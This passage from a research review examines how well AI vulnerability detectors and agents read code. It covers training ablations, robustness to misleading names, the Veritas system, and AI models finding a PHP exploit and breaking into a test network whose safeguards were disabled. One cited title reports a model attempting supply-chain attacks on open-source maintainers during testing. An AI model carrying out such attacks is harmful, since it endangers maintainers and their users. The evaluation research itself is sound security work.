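Trex has the most useful ablation of the training objective. Without pre-training, its AUC fell by 15.7% on average. When pre-training used instructions but no values recorded during execution, the AUC fell by 7.2%. Learning to predict hidden instructions, which requires no execution, accounts for about half of the benefit, and the recorded values account for the rest. This supports the conjecture that a lack of execution data limits such models, but a model without that data still reached an AUC of 0.88. NeuDep's ablation is less informative because it compares full pre-training with none. With pre-training, the model found 12.6% more dependencies and made 31.4% fewer false reports, but only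 under familiar conditions.

More data of the same kind helped little. Trex's performance fell by only about 1% when its first training stage used a third of the functions, and extra files from compilers it had already seen barely improved XDA.

To measure the effect of architecture, SymC's developers kept the network's size the same and changed only the table of distances. One version used the same distance everywhere, so it ignored all order, including order that matters. The other used ordinary text positions, so it had no built-in symmetry. SymC beat the first by 14.5% and the second by 36.4% at predicting which region of memory an instruction uses. The gain may not come from the symmetry alone, because the dependence graph also gives SymC information that the other two versions lack. The architecture doesn't replace pre-training, since a single pass of pre-training raised SymC's score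 on this task by a further 10.8%.

### Costs on ordinary inputs

Removing a useful cue should lower accuracy on ordinary data, and XDA did become less accurate after retraining on altered files. Li and colleagues, by contrast, reported no loss on familiar projects, and CausalVul improved most scores on unedited functions by one to five points. This surprised its developers, who concluded that it had learned more of the real causes of flaws. The gains may instead come from the added classifier and the averaging of 40 predictions, for reasons unrelated to the cues. However, two of the three variants designed for misleading calls lowered GraphCodeBERT's score on functions with such calls from 47% to 35% and 39%.

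VISION's balanced test set understates the share of warnings that would be false in practice. The half-and-half network wrongly flagged about 4% of safe functions. The original collection has about 31 safe functions for every vulnerable one, so at that rate nearly 60% of the network's warnings would be false alarms, even if it has learned to recognise missing checks.

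## Systems in use: what results on real software can show

Fixes to training are meant to change how a model reads code. An AI agent can also compensate for misreading code by running the program, watching it in a debugger and dropping any suspicion that turns out to be wrong. In 2025 and 2026, such systems found serious flaws in real software, which seems hard to reconcile with detectors whose accuracy drops sharply when someone changes the padding or line breaks.

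### An old clue in PHP

In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that security researchers found them in audits with OpenAI and Google models. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both flaws.

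Calif's *php2shell* traces the discovery back to 2004, when Stefan Esser found that PHP's memory limit could give attackers a way in. In 2020, a user reported a seemingly harmless fault in which PHP ran out of memory and failed to clean up. A 2024 audit found the same fault, but nobody proved that an attacker could exploit it, and the developers didn't fix it. When Calif started work in the summer of 2026, it expected to find nothing critical, because the AI labs and many others had already audited PHP extensively with AI. Within a few days, its researchers found the first parts of a working attack by asking questions based on Esser's findings.

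PHP's source and the 2020 report had been public for years, so GPT-5.6 Sol may well have trained on both. Memory could have led the model to the fault, but it could not have supplied a way to exploit it, since the 2024 auditors had examined the same fault without showing that it was dangerous. A working attack also needs the right values and the right order of events, so a detector that has only learned which functions look risky can't produce one.

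People helped the model by choosing the questions. The earlier AI audits had missed the flaws, which suggests that the models had more trouble locating the relevant code than following it. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on Lu and colleagues' altered programs when the prompt named the type of flaw.

OpenAI's own tests of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, partly answer the objection about human help. Experts could confirm the model's findings but not suggest ideas, and it still found new exploitable flaws in a browser and an operating system, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

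### A network with no planted way in

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's earlier test networks contained a deliberate weakness for models to find. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted weakness. The network was also new, so no model could have memorised a published solution.

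GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) adds in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the two successful models ran experiments to test their ideas about the network, and wrote or fixed tools when they needed them. No model had done this in the institute's earlier networks, so the behaviour is good evidence against the view that such models only repeat known attacks.

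The conditions were favourable, though. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. All 12 runs also used the same network, so they show that the model can repeat its success there but not whether it would succeed on other networks.

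The time taken matters more for the question of shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours per run, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours. An agent can make many wrong guesses in that time and can see from the network's response which ones failed. The function detectors and most of the vulnerability detectors in the laboratory tests had to answer immediately, without feedback.

### Counting the failures

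News of a discovery seldom includes the attempts that found nothing. The security company Irregular, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports success rates on FrontierCyber, a set of tasks that require models to find new flaws in real software and hardware:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Calif's discovery, failed at least five times out of six even on the easy tasks. A model can therefore achieve an impressive result on one program and still fail often on others. Both models also did slightly better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not match what is difficult for a model.

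These rates still don't show how many flaws a model missed, because nobody knows how many the software contains. DARPA, the US military's research agency, addressed this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting flaws in real open-source projects. In the August 2025 final, the competing systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and 18 that nobody had planted, though no single system found that many. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, as GPT-4o-mini's rewritten functions seem to have been for the VISION detector.

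None of these results show which cues the models used. PHP's code kept its names, comments and layout, and nobody has tried the same audit on a version with misleading names. On such a version, GPT-5.6 Sol might have found the flaw just as quickly or passed over the function. To learn more, researchers need a system whose first guesses they can examine separately from its checked results.

### Veritas and claims checked by execution

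Zheng, Jana and colleagues (2026) built such a system, *Veritas*, for stripped binaries. It looks for out-of-bounds errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. It works in three stages.

A conventional analysis tool called the Slicer first translates the binary into a more regular intermediate language. It traces data an attacker could control to a memory access that might be unsafe, and passes only the functions along that path to GPT-5.4. The model reads these functions one at a time, keeping a list of values and sizes, and decides whether the access could go out of bounds. It mostly reads decompiled code, but at the two ends of the path it also gets the intermediate language, which preserves details that decompilers lose. In the last stage, a group of AI agents tries to trigger each suspected error by running the program under a debugger, and also uses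 Valgrind, a tool that reports invalid memory accesses.

The test set contained 20 known flaws in 10 open-source projects. For seven of the program versions, with nine of the flaws between them, the researchers checked every suspected error. Some of the systems they compared were:

| System | Language model | Code it received | Flaws found, of 20 | False reports, seven programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
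| Veritas | GPT-5.4 | Stripped binary | 18 | 0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | Source | 5 | 24 |
| RepoAudit | GPT-5.4 | Source, relevant files only | 6 | 21 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | Source | 7 | 186 |
| Claude Code with binary tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | Stripped binary | 5 | 10 |
| AFL++ | None | Instrumented build | 2 | 0 |

Codex and Claude Code are general coding agents. AFL++ is a fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs to find ones that make it crash. It made no false reports because it reported only crashes that had occurred, but without guidance it seldom reached the faulty code.

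The fifth row is the closest to Veritas without the grounding. Claude Code had the same binaries and analysis tools, plus instructions for finding this type of flaw, but it used a different language model. It found 5 flaws, compared with 18 for Veritas. In the second row, Codex used the same model as Veritas, but it received source code, which should have made its task easier. Both rows differ from Veritas in more than the grounding, but together they make it unlikely that the choice of language model explains most of the gap.

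Effort may explain some of the difference. Codex and Claude Code had two hours per audit. At the average times Zheng and colleagues report, examining and checking Veritas's suspected errors one after another would take about seven and a half hours per program in the fully checked set. This would cost about $186 per program, compared with about $21 for an audit by Claude Code.

Zheng and colleagues counted a report as false if it matched none of the known flaws, so a few of the other systems' false reports may have been real discoveries. One program, giflib, accounts for 131 of Claude Code's 186 false reports.

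### What the model suspected and what the system reported

For the seven fully checked programs, the Slicer produced 2,002 paths. GPT-5.4 flagged a possible error in 623 cases, including all nine known flaws. Several of these flags may describe the same flaw, but most were presumably wrong, and the final stage rejected every wrong one.

Veritas's final reports contain no false alarms on these programs, but GPT-5.4 flagged far too much code as suspicious along the way, as many language models did on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. The lack of false alarms is therefore a result for the whole system, while the excess suspicions come from the model's reading of the code. Even so, the 623 cases aren't a fair measure of the model's judgement, because Zheng and colleagues had told it to keep any plausible suspicion for later checking.

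For the other seven program versions, the researchers checked a tenth of the suspicions, 334 out of 3,344, and found two false reports. Over both groups, that makes two false reports in 957 checks, or 0.2%. This figure has the same weakness as accuracy in function start detection, because it counts every wrong guess that the system correctly discarded as a success. A developer who has to read the reports would care instead about how many false ones get through. If the unchecked suspicions were like the checked ones, that number would be about 20 for those seven versions, which contain 11 known flaws. This estimate rests on only two cases, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

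Execution explains why Veritas made so few false reports, but probably not why it found so many flaws. The Slicer's paths connected the attacker's input to the faulty memory access in all 20 cases, using about five functions each. The usual alternative is to collect every function within a few calls of the starting point. With a limit of four calls, this collected an average of 409 functions and made the right connection in only 6 of the 20 cases. The Slicer had thus done much of the data tracing before GPT-5.4 read anything, so Veritas's success is weak evidence of whether the model would follow the data by itself or rely on surface cues.

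The test also left out some conditions that had caused trouble for older detectors. Zheng and colleagues compiled all the programs without optimisation and chose flaws that remained traceable in the binary. Veritas did find a previously unknown flaw in an Apple library for 3D files, and Apple presumably ships that library in optimised form. This is encouraging, but it is a single success, and there is no count of the flaws Veritas missed.

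### Mistakes that a check can't correct

A check can remove a wrong suspicion, but it can't add a flaw that the model never suspected. For a system that reports only what it has confirmed:

share of flaws reported = share the model suspects × share of those the check confirms

If misleading names cause the model to miss half of the flaws, the system's recall can be at most 50%, even with a perfect check of the model's reports. Everything the system reports would still be correct, so its users might never notice the missed flaws.

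One of the flaws in the Veritas test shows how this can happen. The library matio, which reads scientific data files, reserves memory for n pointers of 8 bytes each and then fills n places in a loop. A 64-bit program keeps only the last 64 bits of the product. If n is 2⁶¹, the product is 2⁶⁴ and its last 64 bits are all zero, so the program reserves no space for the pointers but still writes them to memory.

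Claude Code had the source code and found the right function. It dismissed the flaw on the grounds that the amount of memory and the length of the loop both came from the variable `nfunctions` and would therefore "wrap identically", but it overlooked the factor of 8. This may have been a surface reading, since the two expressions share a variable name, but a human reviewer in a hurry could make the same mistake. Claude Code could also have built and run the program to test for the flaw, but it did not, apparently because it had already dismissed it.

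Agents can sometimes recover by searching for longer, as DeepSeek-v4-Flash did on Chen and colleagues' disguised SWE-bench tasks. Someone looking only at the model's score would have missed most of the disguise's effect, so researchers who test agents on altered code should report the number of steps and the cost as well as the result.

A better experiment would give one model the same altered programs twice, once with tools and once without, and record what it first flags in each run. No published study seems to have done this. If the altered names changed what the model first flagged but not its final reports, the tools would be compensating for a shortcut. If they changed neither, the model's reading of the code would be robust to the altered names even without the tools' help.

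The difference matters more in practice when a model's output cannot be checked. Valgrind can confirm that a program has written outside its memory, but no tool can confirm in the same way that a summary describes a program's purpose correctly or that a recovered function name is right. Names had some of their largest effects on summaries, and an analyst who asks a model what a suspicious file does may have only the model's answer to rely on.
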